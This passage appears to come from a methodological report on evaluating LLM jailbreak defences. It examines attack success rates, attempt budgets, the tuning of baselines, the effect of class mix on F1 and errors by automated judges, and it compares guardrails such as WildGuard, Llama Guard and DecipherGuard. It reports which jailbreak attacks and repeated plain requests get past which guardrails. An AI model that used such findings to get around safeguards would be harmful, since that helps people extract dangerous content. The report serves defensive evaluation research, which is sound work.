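The attempt budget alone can change an attack success rate (ASR) enormously. As a control, Luo and Han sent the 100 plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench to models without a defence, and counted a goal as reached if any attempt succeeded:

| Model | Average for one attempt | Within 5 | Within 15 | Within 36 | Within 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 33% | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
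| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 7% | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 look equally safe after one attempt but are 31 percentage points apart after 80. If every request had the same 33% chance of success on each attempt, about 86% would succeed within five attempts. The actual figures are much lower because the models comply with some requests almost every time and with others rarely or never. GPT-3.5 apparently consistently refuses more requests. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the ASR after 80 attempts from the ASR after one, and has to test every defence with the same number of attempts.

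On Vicuna, asking plainly 80 times also did better than all four jailbreak methods with the same budget. The best of the four, ReNeLLM, succeeded for 91% of goals. A test that used only those four methods would have missed the strongest of the attacks compared.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of defences. Suppose a perplexity filter always blocks an attacker's prompts for 90 of 100 goals and always passes them for the other 10. Suppose also that a defence that alters prompts at random, like SmoothLLM, has a 5% chance of letting any prompt through on each attempt. If the model answers whatever gets through, the ASRs after one attempt are 10% for the filter and 5% for the random defence. If the attacker sends each prompt 20 times, the filter's ASR stays at 10% while the random defence's rises to about 64%.

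### When two attack success rates are comparable

Equal attempts alone don't make two ASRs comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying success probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and resources. They require that the underlying probabilities be comparable (conceptual coherence) and that the ASRs measure them accurately (measurement validity).

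Their main example of a failure of coherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2. An attack that varies how the model samples its answers had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But the first attack counted as a success if any of 392 answers per goal succeeded, while GCG had only one answer per goal.

ASRs also depend on how attack prompts are developed and tested. An attacker may optimise a separate prompt for each harmful request or use one template for all of them. The evaluator may test a jailbreak on the requests used to develop it or on new ones. Even with the same number of attempts, a defence faces a harder test from prompts optimised for each test request than from a general template.

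Success rates for the same model can differ greatly between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 83% of plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model succeeded within 50 attempts, while Luo and Han found that only 9% did within 80. The first study used a setting that makes answers more random, a different judge, and a different list of 160 requests. Some of those requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the list's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A table that takes ASRs for different defences from different papers may therefore reflect differences in request lists or sampling settings rather than in the defences.

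Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee valid measurements either, because the judge may make more mistakes on answers from one attack or model than on those from another. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the ranking of seven models depended on how the study measured success.

### Can different attacks give a fair comparison?

Critics object that adapted attacks differ in quality, so a defence may look strong only because its attackers were less skilled. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that valid comparisons don't require identical procedures. To compare the risk of toxic speech in English and French, for example, evaluators need one definition of toxicity but different tests for the two languages. Similarly, evaluators may need different attacks for different defences to estimate the same quantity, which is the highest success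 rate that any attacker with a given level of access and budget could achieve.

When each defence faces attacks adapted to it, differences in the attackers' skill become measurement error. If the judge is accurate, a poor attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, but not weaker. Suppose adapted attacks succeed 60% of the time against one defence and 20% against another. The first defence is certainly vulnerable, but the second may have done better only because its attackers were less skilled.

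Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can reveal a poor attack. An attack should succeed when the defence is switched off, and a larger budget should never lower its success rate. If doubling the length of the search finds many more successes, the original search was too short. A new attack should also work on a defence that others have already broken. An attack can pass all these checks and still miss a weakness, but if it fails them, its low success rate is poor evidence that the defence works.

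Another objection is that adapted attacks are hard to reproduce. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used software agents to turn 30 published attacks into runnable code. On average, the attack success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so individual attacks may have been further off. Still, the result suggests that others can often repeat an attack once its designers have described it. But someone has to adapt the attack again before it can be used as an adaptive attack on a different defence.

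Fixed sets also allow paired comparisons, in which every system faces the same prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses a paired method and standardises the whole process from experimental design to grading. Pairing can make a small difference much more convincing. If attacks succeed for 20 of 100 goals against one defence and for 12 of a different 100 against a second, the gap could easily be chance. But suppose both defences face the same 100 goals, and the 12 are all among the 20. The defences then differ on eight goals, and the second does better on all of them. If each defence were equally likely to win each of those eight, the probability that all eight would favour the same defence would be 1 in 128.

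Evaluators who use adapted attacks can keep much of this benefit by testing every defence on the same harmful goals and comparing the results goal by goal. The prompts will differ, but some goals are harder to achieve than others whatever the attack, so pairing results by goal still removes part of the random variation.

### Attacks chosen without a defence

A fixed set of attacks can also miss those that target specific defences if researchers choose the attacks by testing them on undefended models. Luo and Han chose five attacks this way and acknowledge that they may have missed some. They decided against choosing attacks for each defence because it could look like cherry-picking, and against running every attack on every defence because it would take too many resources.

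Their own results show that the best attack depends on the type of defence. Without a defence, ReNeLLM had the lowest ASR of the five attacks on Vicuna, at 91%, but it had the highest against 11 of the 12 guardrails or combinations that screen prompts. SequentialBreak had the highest ASR against all 13 that screen answers. Part of ReNeLLM's lead may come from its 80 attempts, since some of the other attacks had only 5 or 15.

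One of the five attacks is called Adaptive, which could mislead readers, because Luo and Han used the template and optimised string from its designers' published code without adapting them to any defence. The attack's ASR fell from 100% to zero with either PromptGuard 2 or WildGuard, but that doesn't show how either guardrail would perform against an attacker who had studied that guardrail.

Evaluators can reduce cherry-picking by running the same varied attacks on every defence and counting a goal as reached if any attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend this count over a separate average for each attack, because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works. Two of the input guardrails Luo and Han tested show the difference between the two measures. One is WildGuard, and the other combines a perplexity filter with gpt-oss-safeguard, a guardrail model from OpenAI.

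| Guardrail | Average reduction in ASR | Highest ASR on Vicuna | Highest ASR on GPT-3.5 | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 79.9% | 60% | 72% | −9.6% |
| Perplexity filter with gpt-oss-safeguard | 76.4% | 47% | 55% | −9.4% |

WildGuard has the lower average ASR over the five attacks, but the combination has the lower ASR against ReNeLLM, the most successful attack on both. The two defences reduce the model's usefulness by almost the same amount, so a difference in usefulness doesn't explain the reversal. Counting a goal as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds on it would give each defence an ASR at least as high as its ASR against ReNeLLM, since other attacks may succeed on goals where ReNeLLM fails.

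### Why unseen sources are not enough

Tests on unseen sources, such as those that hold out one dataset at a time, estimate a defence's average performance on prompts whose writers were not trying to beat it, while adaptive tests estimate how badly it can do when someone looks for its weakest point. A guardrail may detect 95% of jailbreaks from a new collection yet consistently miss one style of request. An attacker who finds that style could then use it for any harmful request.

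Resistance to adaptive attacks doesn't show how a defence will treat unfamiliar harmless prompts, such as the emails that Fomin's probe often blocked.

The tests an operator needs depend on the attackers it expects. If most of them copy jailbreaks from public websites, performance on unseen collections of jailbreaks may be a reasonable guide to how well the defence will work. An operator who expects skilled attackers with time to experiment also needs adaptive tests. These should keep the guardrail at the false positive rate it will have in deployment, because developers could otherwise lower the threshold for the attack test and raise it again for ordinary users.

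## How much tuning a baseline is owed

Anyone who compares a new defence with existing ones has to decide how much to tune the existing ones. Two of the four views conflict on this. People who insist on a baseline's original settings would not tune it, while people who match false positive rates have to change at least its threshold. The other two views, which call for testing on unseen sources or with adapted attacks, don't specify how the settings should be chosen.

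### Three standards

Evaluators can run a baseline with its published settings and do no further tuning. This takes little work and stops them from weakening the baseline, on purpose or by accident. Luo and Han mostly worked this way, and for several prompt-based defences they copied the wording from the original papers or code. But one baseline works by showing the model sample refusals, and they used ten samples where the original used one or two, which may have helped or hurt it. A bigger problem is that researchers can still tune their new defence on the models and data in their own paper, while each baseline keeps settings chosen for other models and data.

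Another standard is an equal search budget. Authors who try 20 versions of their own defence also try 20 versions of each baseline, using the same validation data. Readers can check this if the paper gives the counts, but authors rarely count the versions they dropped before the final experiments. The extra trials take computing time, and the same number of trials doesn't tune every defence equally thoroughly. Twenty trials cover most useful thresholds for a perplexity filter, but only a few of a classifier's possible combinations of layer, token position, training data and threshold.

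The most demanding standard is to have each baseline tuned by someone who understands it and wants it to win. That person would notice mistakes that an automatic search repeats in every trial, such as a wrong range of values. But this standard doesn't define when to stop tuning, and readers can't check how hard the evaluators tried. The person tuning the baseline may also change it so much that it becomes a different defence.

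### What a longer search is worth

Suppose that a new defence and a baseline are equally good, and that attacks succeed for 20% of goals against either. With 100 test goals, the standard error of a measured attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The authors try 20 configurations of the new defence on the test goals, all with a true ASR of 20%, and report the lowest result. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 20 results is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value, which is about 7.5 points. The new defence therefore reports an ASR of about 12.5%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 12.8%.) The authors run the baseline once, and it reports 20% on average. The new defence seems to stop more than a third of the attacks that get past the baseline, although the two are identical.

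Searches can be longer than this. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for 48 combinations of system prompts and classifier settings. On the other hand, configurations tested on the same goals tend to err together, which shrinks the effect. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from luck is

$$4\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_m \ \text{points}$$

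where $e_m$ is the average lead of the best of $m$ independent results, in standard errors. It is 1.16 for 5 configurations, 1.87 for 20 and 2.23 for 48.

| Configurations tried | Reported ASR, independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.3% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| 48 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 16.0% |

A validation set removes this bias. If the authors choose among the 20 configurations on 100 other goals, the winning configuration averages 20% on the test goals, because its luck on the validation goals doesn't carry over.

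That doesn't make an unequal search fair, because configurations usually differ in quality. Suppose their true ASRs vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each result also has the sampling error of about 4 points. The results then have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the best of 20 averages 9.4% on the validation goals. Half of its lead over the 20% average is luck, so it averages 14.7% on the test goals. If the baseline's settings vary in the same way but the authors run only a typical one, the baseline averages 20%. Other teams could reproduce this 5-point gap, but it exists only because the authors tuned one defence and not the other.

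### Choosing settings on held-out results

A dataset left out of training is no longer a fair test if its results guide the choice of settings. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results for Gemma and Qwen have this problem, because he also used them to pick the layer and token position. For Llama, he tried seven combinations, with LODO accuracies from 71.6% to 82.3%. He used the final layer (81.8%), which he describes as a default that matches earlier work, although layer 27 did slightly better.

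We can roughly estimate how much such a choice can matter from his accuracies for each dataset. We leave out each of the 17 datasets in turn, choose the combination of layer and token position that does best on the other 16, and check its accuracy on the one left out. This selects layer 27 at the last token of the user's message in every case except LLMail. When LLMail is left out, it selects layer 31 at the very last token of the prompt, which detects only 29.1% of the LLMail attacks, compared with 84.0% for layer 27.

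| How the layer and token position are chosen | LODO accuracy |
|---|---|
| For each dataset, from the other 16 | About 77% |
| Once, from the results on all 17 | 82.3% |
| For each dataset, from its own results | About 85% |

All three figures come from the same seven combinations. One dataset causes the entire drop to 77%, so the size of the effect would probably be quite different in another collection. The 77% is also approximate, since a proper test would choose among classifiers trained on neither the dataset in question nor the one used to score them. That would require training 952 classifiers, one for each of the seven combinations and each of the 136 pairs of datasets. This would be feasible for his probe, which trains in minutes.

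### One model, four prompts

In Fomin's main comparison, the Llama judge had only a plain instruction. His separate test of four prompts, on 10,054 indirect injections and harmless texts, shows how much that choice mattered:

| Method | Indirect injections detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, prompt names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
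| Judge, three examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe at its default threshold | 68.2% | 3.4% |

With the plain instruction, the judge is 57 points behind the probe, though it also blocks fewer harmless texts. Adding three examples brings their false positive rates level and cuts the gap to 22 points. The probe is still ahead, but a reader who saw only the plain-instruction result would greatly overestimate its lead.

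The four prompts tried for the judge are not far short of the seven combinations that Fomin tried for the probe. But the probe also learned from tens of thousands of labelled prompts, while the judge's prompts contained at most three examples. An advocate for the judge would at least have added the examples to the prompt that names indirect injection, since that prompt had the lowest false positive rate.

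An advocate would also have reconsidered a fifth prompt, which asked the judge to reason before deciding. Fomin excluded it because the model's output ended before reaching a verdict on any of the adversarial inputs, which he calls a practical limitation of judges. The plain version had a limit of ten output tokens. He doesn't give the limit for the fifth prompt, but raising it would be the obvious thing to try.

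Fomin ran another baseline in the study, a prompt-injection classifier from Deepset, as supplied. It detected 99.8% of harmful requests but also blocked 82.4% of harmless prompts. Nobody would use a classifier that blocks so many harmless prompts, so the result mostly shows that this one needed a different threshold.

He is more careful about the training techniques that failed to improve his probe on unseen datasets. He calls his tuning of them reasonable but not exhaustive, and says that better settings may exist for one of them. Authors who report that a baseline failed could include the same caveats.

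### DecipherGuard and an untrained baseline

Sometimes a baseline lacks training data rather than tuning. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer to Llama Guard 3 that turns encoded or translated prompts back into ordinary English. It also fine-tunes the guardrail with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small number of new ones. The extended guardrail blocks 94.05% of jailbreaks, compared with 57.65% for Llama Guard as supplied.

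A fair comparison depends on the training data of both the defence and the baseline. Yang and colleagues applied ten attack methods to 1,879 harmful requests, which gave 18,790 jailbreaks. They split each attack type at random and used 940 prompts to fine-tune DecipherGuard, 10% for validation and 15,032 for testing. DecipherGuard had therefore trained on about 94 examples of every attack type in the test. It had also seen many of the test requests in another version. For any test prompt, the chance that at least one of the other nine versions of its request was in the training set is about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). DecipherGuard's deciphering layer also handles exactly the three obfuscation methods in the test.

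Llama Guard had none of this preparation. Yang and colleagues say its training data contained no jailbreaks, citing Inan and colleagues. But they described the first Llama Guard in 2023, so their description doesn't settle what the third version was trained on.

Fortunately, Yang and colleagues also tested each addition separately. They publish an overall score, the square root of the detection rate times the share of harmless prompts allowed, from which the false positive rates follow:

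| Version | Fine-tuned on the 940 jailbreaks | Jailbreaks blocked | False positive rate (by arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard as supplied | No | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With the deciphering layer | No | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With LoRA | Yes | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both (DecipherGuard) | Yes | 94.05% | 1.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives DecipherGuard's detection rate as 92.09%. That can't be right if the overall score is 96.44%, because the guardrail would have to allow more than 100% of harmless prompts.)

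DecipherGuard leads Llama Guard as supplied by 36 points, but it leads a Llama Guard with the same fine-tuning by only 1.7. The 36-point lead is therefore poor evidence that DecipherGuard is the better design, and 1.7 points is the fairer figure for that comparison. The larger lead is still good evidence that a guardrail can learn these ten attack types from a few examples. Many operators could do the same fine-tuning, which took 58 minutes on two graphics cards. For an operator with no jailbreaks to train on, the relevant gain is the 18.6 points from deciphering alone, provided that attackers use the disguises it covers.

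Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from the guardrail blocking more prompts in general. All the fine-tuning examples were jailbreaks labelled "unsafe", and the false positive rate rose about ninefold, from a very low level. The 2,000 harmless test prompts are ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the guardrail learned to recognise harmful requests or just the ten attack formats. Adding harmless requests in those formats would help to show which it learned.

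The perplexity filter in the same study shows that tuning a baseline doesn't guarantee it will be usable. Yang and colleagues set the filter's threshold on harmless prompts, giving 1% as an example of an acceptable false positive rate. But the filter's published scores imply that it blocked about 27% of the harmless test prompts and only 28.67% of the jailbreaks. An advocate for the filter would have checked the false positive rate again on new harmless prompts and corrected the threshold.

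### What other fields found when they retuned their baselines

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have gone back and tuned old methods properly. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, did this for networks that predict the next word or character of a text. They compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two newer ones, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was designed by an automated search. They used an automatic tuner to adjust learning rates and similar settings, and a validation set to choose which version to test. The figures below are perplexities (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters.

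| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first after tuning. Melis and colleagues think the highway network gained less because its developers had already tuned it more, which they call almost unavoidable when developing a new model. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) also got top results from a well-tuned LSTM.

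Reusing settings tuned on another dataset can change how a baseline ranks. On a second text collection, WikiText-2, an LSTM with the settings that suited the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, worse than both the highway network (75.6) and NAS (69.8), which were tuned on WikiText-2. When Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM on WikiText-2 too, its perplexity fell to 65.9, the best of the three.

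They also checked how much of the tuner's success was luck by retraining the best versions from new random starting points. The tuner's best validation results were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. Luck mattered less than in the best-of-20 example because these configurations differed in quality. The tuner needed many trials, about 1,500 for one LSTM, but a plain grid with five values for each of six settings would have needed 15,625. (The paper's figure of nearly 8,000 comes from calculating 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.) Two searches with the same number of trials can therefore be very unequal if one uses a better search method.

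*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found worse problems in metric learning, where a network learns to place images of similar things close together. Most papers had no validation set and reported the best test-set accuracy reached during training. Many also copied low scores for two classic methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods. Some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that set an important parameter of one method to 1, when the best value is around 0.1.

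Musgrave and colleagues gave each of 14 methods 50 rounds of automatic search, with cross-validation inside the training data. On a dataset of bird photographs, the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, had the highest accuracy at finding a matching image, 68.1%. On cars it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best method, and on products 73.1%, compared with 76.2%. Newer methods had therefore brought some progress, but far less than the doubling of accuracy that papers often claimed. Some later gains did remain under fair tuning. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) reports that its method, tuned without feedback from the test set, still gave the best results on three of four datasets.

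Their experiments also show why an equal tuning budget can fall short of what a method's advocate would do. They trained every method on batches of 32 images. FastAP did poorly on the birds, but caught up with the other methods when they raised the batch size to 256. The search could not have found this because it did not vary batch size.

The closest precedent for guardrails is domain generalisation, where researchers train an image classifier on several sources and test it on another, as in LODO testing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, gave nine methods 20 random trials for each test source and repeated the whole study three times. The baseline was ordinary training on the pooled data. They chose settings in three ways, and the way they chose changed the results:

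| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training sources | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training source left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test source | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Choosing settings on the test source added about 2 points for most methods and 3.2 for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for patterns that hold across all sources. This moved it from one point behind ordinary training to slightly ahead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore want authors to specify how to choose settings as part of any method they propose, and to label results clearly if the test source influenced the choice.

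They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers. Their baseline beat the best published results partly because they used a larger network, which might have helped the other methods too.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) objects to choosing a version by its validation results on familiar sources. Misleading patterns in the training sources also appear in validation images from those sources, so the version that looks best there may do badly elsewhere, and the protocol may understate what existing methods can do. Guardrails have the same problem. Fomin's probes were all nearly perfect in ordinary cross-validation, so their scores gave little basis for choosing between them. Leaving out each training source in turn may not help. It did worse than validation on familiar sources in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, mainly on one artificial dataset, and it would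 have picked a poor setting for LLMail.

### How far the lesson carries over

The trouble has the same cause in jailbreak defences, where developers tune their own method as they build it but run baselines with settings from elsewhere. The effects may be even larger, since rewording a prompt changed the judge's detection rate more than retuning changed any result in these three fields.

The conclusion that old and new methods perform about equally is less likely to hold for jailbreak defences. The methods in those studies learned the same task from the same data, whereas jailbreak defences work in different ways and look for different things. For example, no amount of tuning will give a perplexity filter a usable threshold for fluent jailbreaks.

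Tuning a defence also requires a limit on false positives, because a tuner that only minimises the ASR will end up with a defence that refuses everything. In the other fields, a tuner could optimise accuracy or perplexity alone.

Tuning also takes far more computation in some settings than in others. Once a guardrail has scored a set of prompts, an evaluator can try every threshold without rerunning the guardrail, and testing a new prompt for a judge takes one more pass through the data. Comparing 20 configurations of a defence such as SmoothLLM against an attack that makes 80 attempts on each of 100 goals takes 160,000 attempts, not counting any needed to adapt the attack to each configuration.

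Every baseline should at least have its threshold or prompt tuned, because this is easy and can change a result by tens of points. Attacking 20 versions of every baseline takes much more work, so it is reasonable to skip that. Retraining a baseline also takes more work, but when the new defence has trained on the kinds of attack in the test, at least one baseline should train on the same examples. DecipherGuard's lead shrank from 36 points to 1.7 in the one comparison where the baseline had done so.

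## How class mix, judges and sample size change a ranking

Even after evaluators have tuned every baseline, a gap between two published scores may come mostly from the test sets, the judge or chance. The test sets may hold different shares of malicious prompts, and the judge may misclassify one defence's answers more often than the other's.

### The share of malicious prompts

DeBERTa, one of the small classifiers that Zizzo and colleagues trained, has an F1 score of 0.97 on their main test set and 0.67 on their out-of-distribution data. But malicious prompts make up 16.2% of the first set and only 3.5% of the second, and F1 depends on that share. If *r* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate (FPR) and *b* the number of harmless prompts for each malicious one, then

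$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + b f}$$

The main set has 5.2 harmless prompts for each malicious one, and the out-of-distribution data has 27.5. DeBERTa's FPR is 0.4% on the first and 2.9% on the second. With the out-of-distribution rates and the main set's mix, F1 would be 2 × 0.91 / (1 + 0.91 + 5.2 × 0.029), or 0.88. The same formula gives the fourth combination:

| DeBERTa's rates | F1 with 16.2% malicious | F1 with 3.5% malicious |
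|---|---|---|
| Main set: 96.3% detected at 0.4% FPR | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Out-of-distribution: 91.0% detected at 2.9% FPR | 0.88 | 0.67 |

How much of the fall comes from the mix depends on the order of the calculation. Restoring the main set's mix recovers 0.21 of the 0.30, but starting from the main set and changing only the mix lowers the score by just 0.04. The formula multiplies *b* by *f*, so extra harmless prompts lower the score slightly while the FPR is tiny and a lot once it has risen. DeBERTa did get worse on unfamiliar data, and the change in mix then made the fall larger.

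The mix can also reorder the guardrails. These are four of the guardrails on the out-of-distribution data, with their published F1 scores and the scores they would have had with the main set's mix:

| Guardrail | Detection at FPR | F1 as published (3.5% malicious) | F1 with 16.2% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.5% at 1.2% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% at 2.9% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 39.6% at under 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
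| Granite Guardian | 94.4% at 5.2% | 0.56 | 0.85 |

GPT-2 drops from first to third and Granite Guardian rises from last to second, although no guardrail classifies any kind of prompt differently. GPT-2 and DeBERTa swap places when about 6.4% of prompts are malicious. In the published column, Granite Guardian is also level with a random forest that misses 60% of attacks.

Accuracy is even less informative on such data. A guardrail that blocks nothing would be right on 96.5% of the out-of-distribution prompts, compared with 96.9% for DeBERTa and 94.8% for Granite Guardian.

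Detection rate, FPR and AUC don't depend on the mix, so differences in mix are no obstacle to comparing them across datasets, though they still depend on which prompts the datasets contain. Precision, F1, accuracy and the area under the precision-recall curve all change with the mix. (For random scores, that last area is about equal to the share of malicious prompts, so its floor is about 0.16 on one of these sets and 0.04 on the other.)

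Precision matters to operators whose staff review every flagged prompt, because it determines how much of that time goes to false alarms. But they need the precision at their own mix of malicious and benign prompts, which is unlikely to match a test set's. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, DeBERTa's out-of-distribution rates give a precision of about 3%. Operators can calculate this from a detection rate and an FPR, but not from an F1 score alone.

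### Rankings by average F1

Many comparisons average F1 over several datasets. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* does this for specialist guardrails, moderation services and two general-purpose models. Artificial Analysis produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guardrails in the ranking, but says it did the analysis independently. The headline score weights three datasets equally: WildGuardTest, with 1,699 prompts; ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts from a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic; and XSTest, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe.

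Weighting datasets equally stops ToxicChat from dominating because of its size, but it doesn't remove the effect of class mix. For example, guardrail C might detect 90% of unsafe prompts at an FPR of 5%, and guardrail D 75% at an FPR of 1%, with each guardrail's rates staying the same across datasets.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with ToxicChat's mix | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| F1 with XSTest's mix | 0.92 | 0.85 |
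| Average of the two | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Average after adding another dataset with XSTest's mix | 0.85 | 0.83 |

D leads when the score covers two datasets, and C leads when a third is added, purely because the third has many unsafe prompts. The choice of datasets therefore determines how much missed attacks count relative to false alarms, and no operator chose that weighting. Artificial Analysis also charts, for each dataset, the share of unsafe content caught against the share of safe content allowed, and tells readers to decide which error matters more to them. Those charts are a better basis for choosing a guardrail than the headline score.

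### When the judge's errors depend on the defence

Mistakes by the judge can also distort an attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the true ASR is *a*, the judge misses a share *m* of the harmful answers, and it wrongly counts a share *e* of the others as harmful. The reported ASR is then

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)\,e$$

If *m* and *e* are the same for two defences, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *e*). If both error rates are 10%, a true gap of 10 points is reported as 8, and the better defence still ranks higher.

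A judge can change the order of two defences when its error rates differ between them. Suppose defence A adds instructions to the prompt, after which the model often responds to a jailbreak with vague, harmless remarks on the subject. Defence B replaces suspicious exchanges with a fixed refusal. The true ASRs are 12% for A and 15% for B, and the judge misses 10% of harmful answers from both. It mistakes 10% of A's harmless answers for harmful ones, but only 1% of B's, because a fixed refusal is easy to recognise. The reported ASRs are about 20% for A and 14% for B, so B ranks above A even though its true ASR is higher.

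Luo and Han checked four automated judges against their own labels before choosing one for CASCADE. The HarmBench judge, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers, matched their labels on 82% of outputs from undefended models and 90% of outputs from defended ones. The other three judges also did better on defended outputs, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. The outputs came from ten experiments, 50 from each, and Luo and Han picked four of the ten because the automated labels looked questionable. The published accuracies fit 350 undefended outputs and 150 defended ones, which suggests that those four experiments were all undefended. If the judge was right on 90% of the other undefended outputs too, it needed to be right on only 76% of the outputs from those four to reach 82% overall. The defence itself might then have no effect on the judge's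 accuracy.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests the problem more directly, on answers that people had labelled. It reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on those of other models and defences, where the wording differs. Attacks also affect how well judges do, partly because some produce distorted text, but the effect varies with the model under attack. A judge's overall accuracy on some other set of answers therefore can't show that its errors are equal across the defences being compared.

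Evaluators can correct for unequal errors if people label a random sample of each defence's answers. The true rate is (reported rate − *e*) / (1 − *m* − *e*). For defence A above, this gives (19.6% − 10%) / 0.8, or 12%. The correction adds uncertainty because *m* and *e* are estimated from a limited sample.

### Six evaluators on the same answers

Judges also differ in what they count as success. Wang and colleagues count an attack only if GPT-4o gives the answer the top score on a five-point scale of harm. A more lenient judge would also count partial answers.

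*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six automated evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models, and Mu counted partly successful jailbreaks as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 non-refusal answers from GPT-4o mini, of which people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks.

JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed best with the human labels on both. StrongReject came second. It first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. HarmBench's judge came third, with 88.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score there. The error counts below follow by arithmetic from the published rates:

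| Evaluator | F1 on JailbreakQR | F1 on JailMeter-Eva | Successes missed (of 73) | Failures counted as successes (of 257) | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | | 22.1% |
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 89.8% | 85.0% | 8 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2% | 69.6% | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

Class mix also affects F1 scores. JADES detects a slightly larger share of successful jailbreaks on JailMeter-Eva than on JailbreakQR (about 92% against 90.5%) and has a lower false positive rate (3.9% against 5.8%). But its F1 score is lower on JailMeter-Eva, because successful jailbreaks make up only 22% of that dataset, compared with just over half of JailbreakQR.

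JailbreakBench's judge makes three times as many errors as JADES on JailMeter-Eva, yet their attack success rates (ASRs) are only 2.5 points apart, because missed successes and false ones partly cancel. When a defence works well, there are few real successes to miss, so false successes are no longer offset. If only 2% of a defended model's non-refusing answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, JADES would report about 6% and JailbreakBench's judge about 13%. With either judge, most of the reported successes would be false, and two good defences might get different ASRs only because the judge mislabels harmless answers from one more often than from the other.

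In Mu's ranking of evaluators, JADES came first on both datasets. One of them, JailbreakQR, comes from JADES's own developers and might favour it, but the other, JailMeter-Eva, comes from JailMeter's developers. Five of the evaluators used the same language model as their judge, while HarmBench's judge kept its own, so the results for those five compare methods rather than the evaluators as released. Both datasets vary the attack but not the defence, so the results can't show whether any evaluator treats different defences alike.

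### Blocking a prompt or preventing a harmful answer

Because a model may refuse a jailbreak that its guardrail lets through, Wang and colleagues report the pass guardrail rate (PGR), the share of jailbreak attempts that get past the guardrail, as well as the ASR. These are averages over nine attacks on Llama 3:

| Guardrail | What it screens | PGR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompts | 95.8% | 23.9% |
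| Llama Guard | Answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompts | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | Answers | 15.8% | 15.8% |
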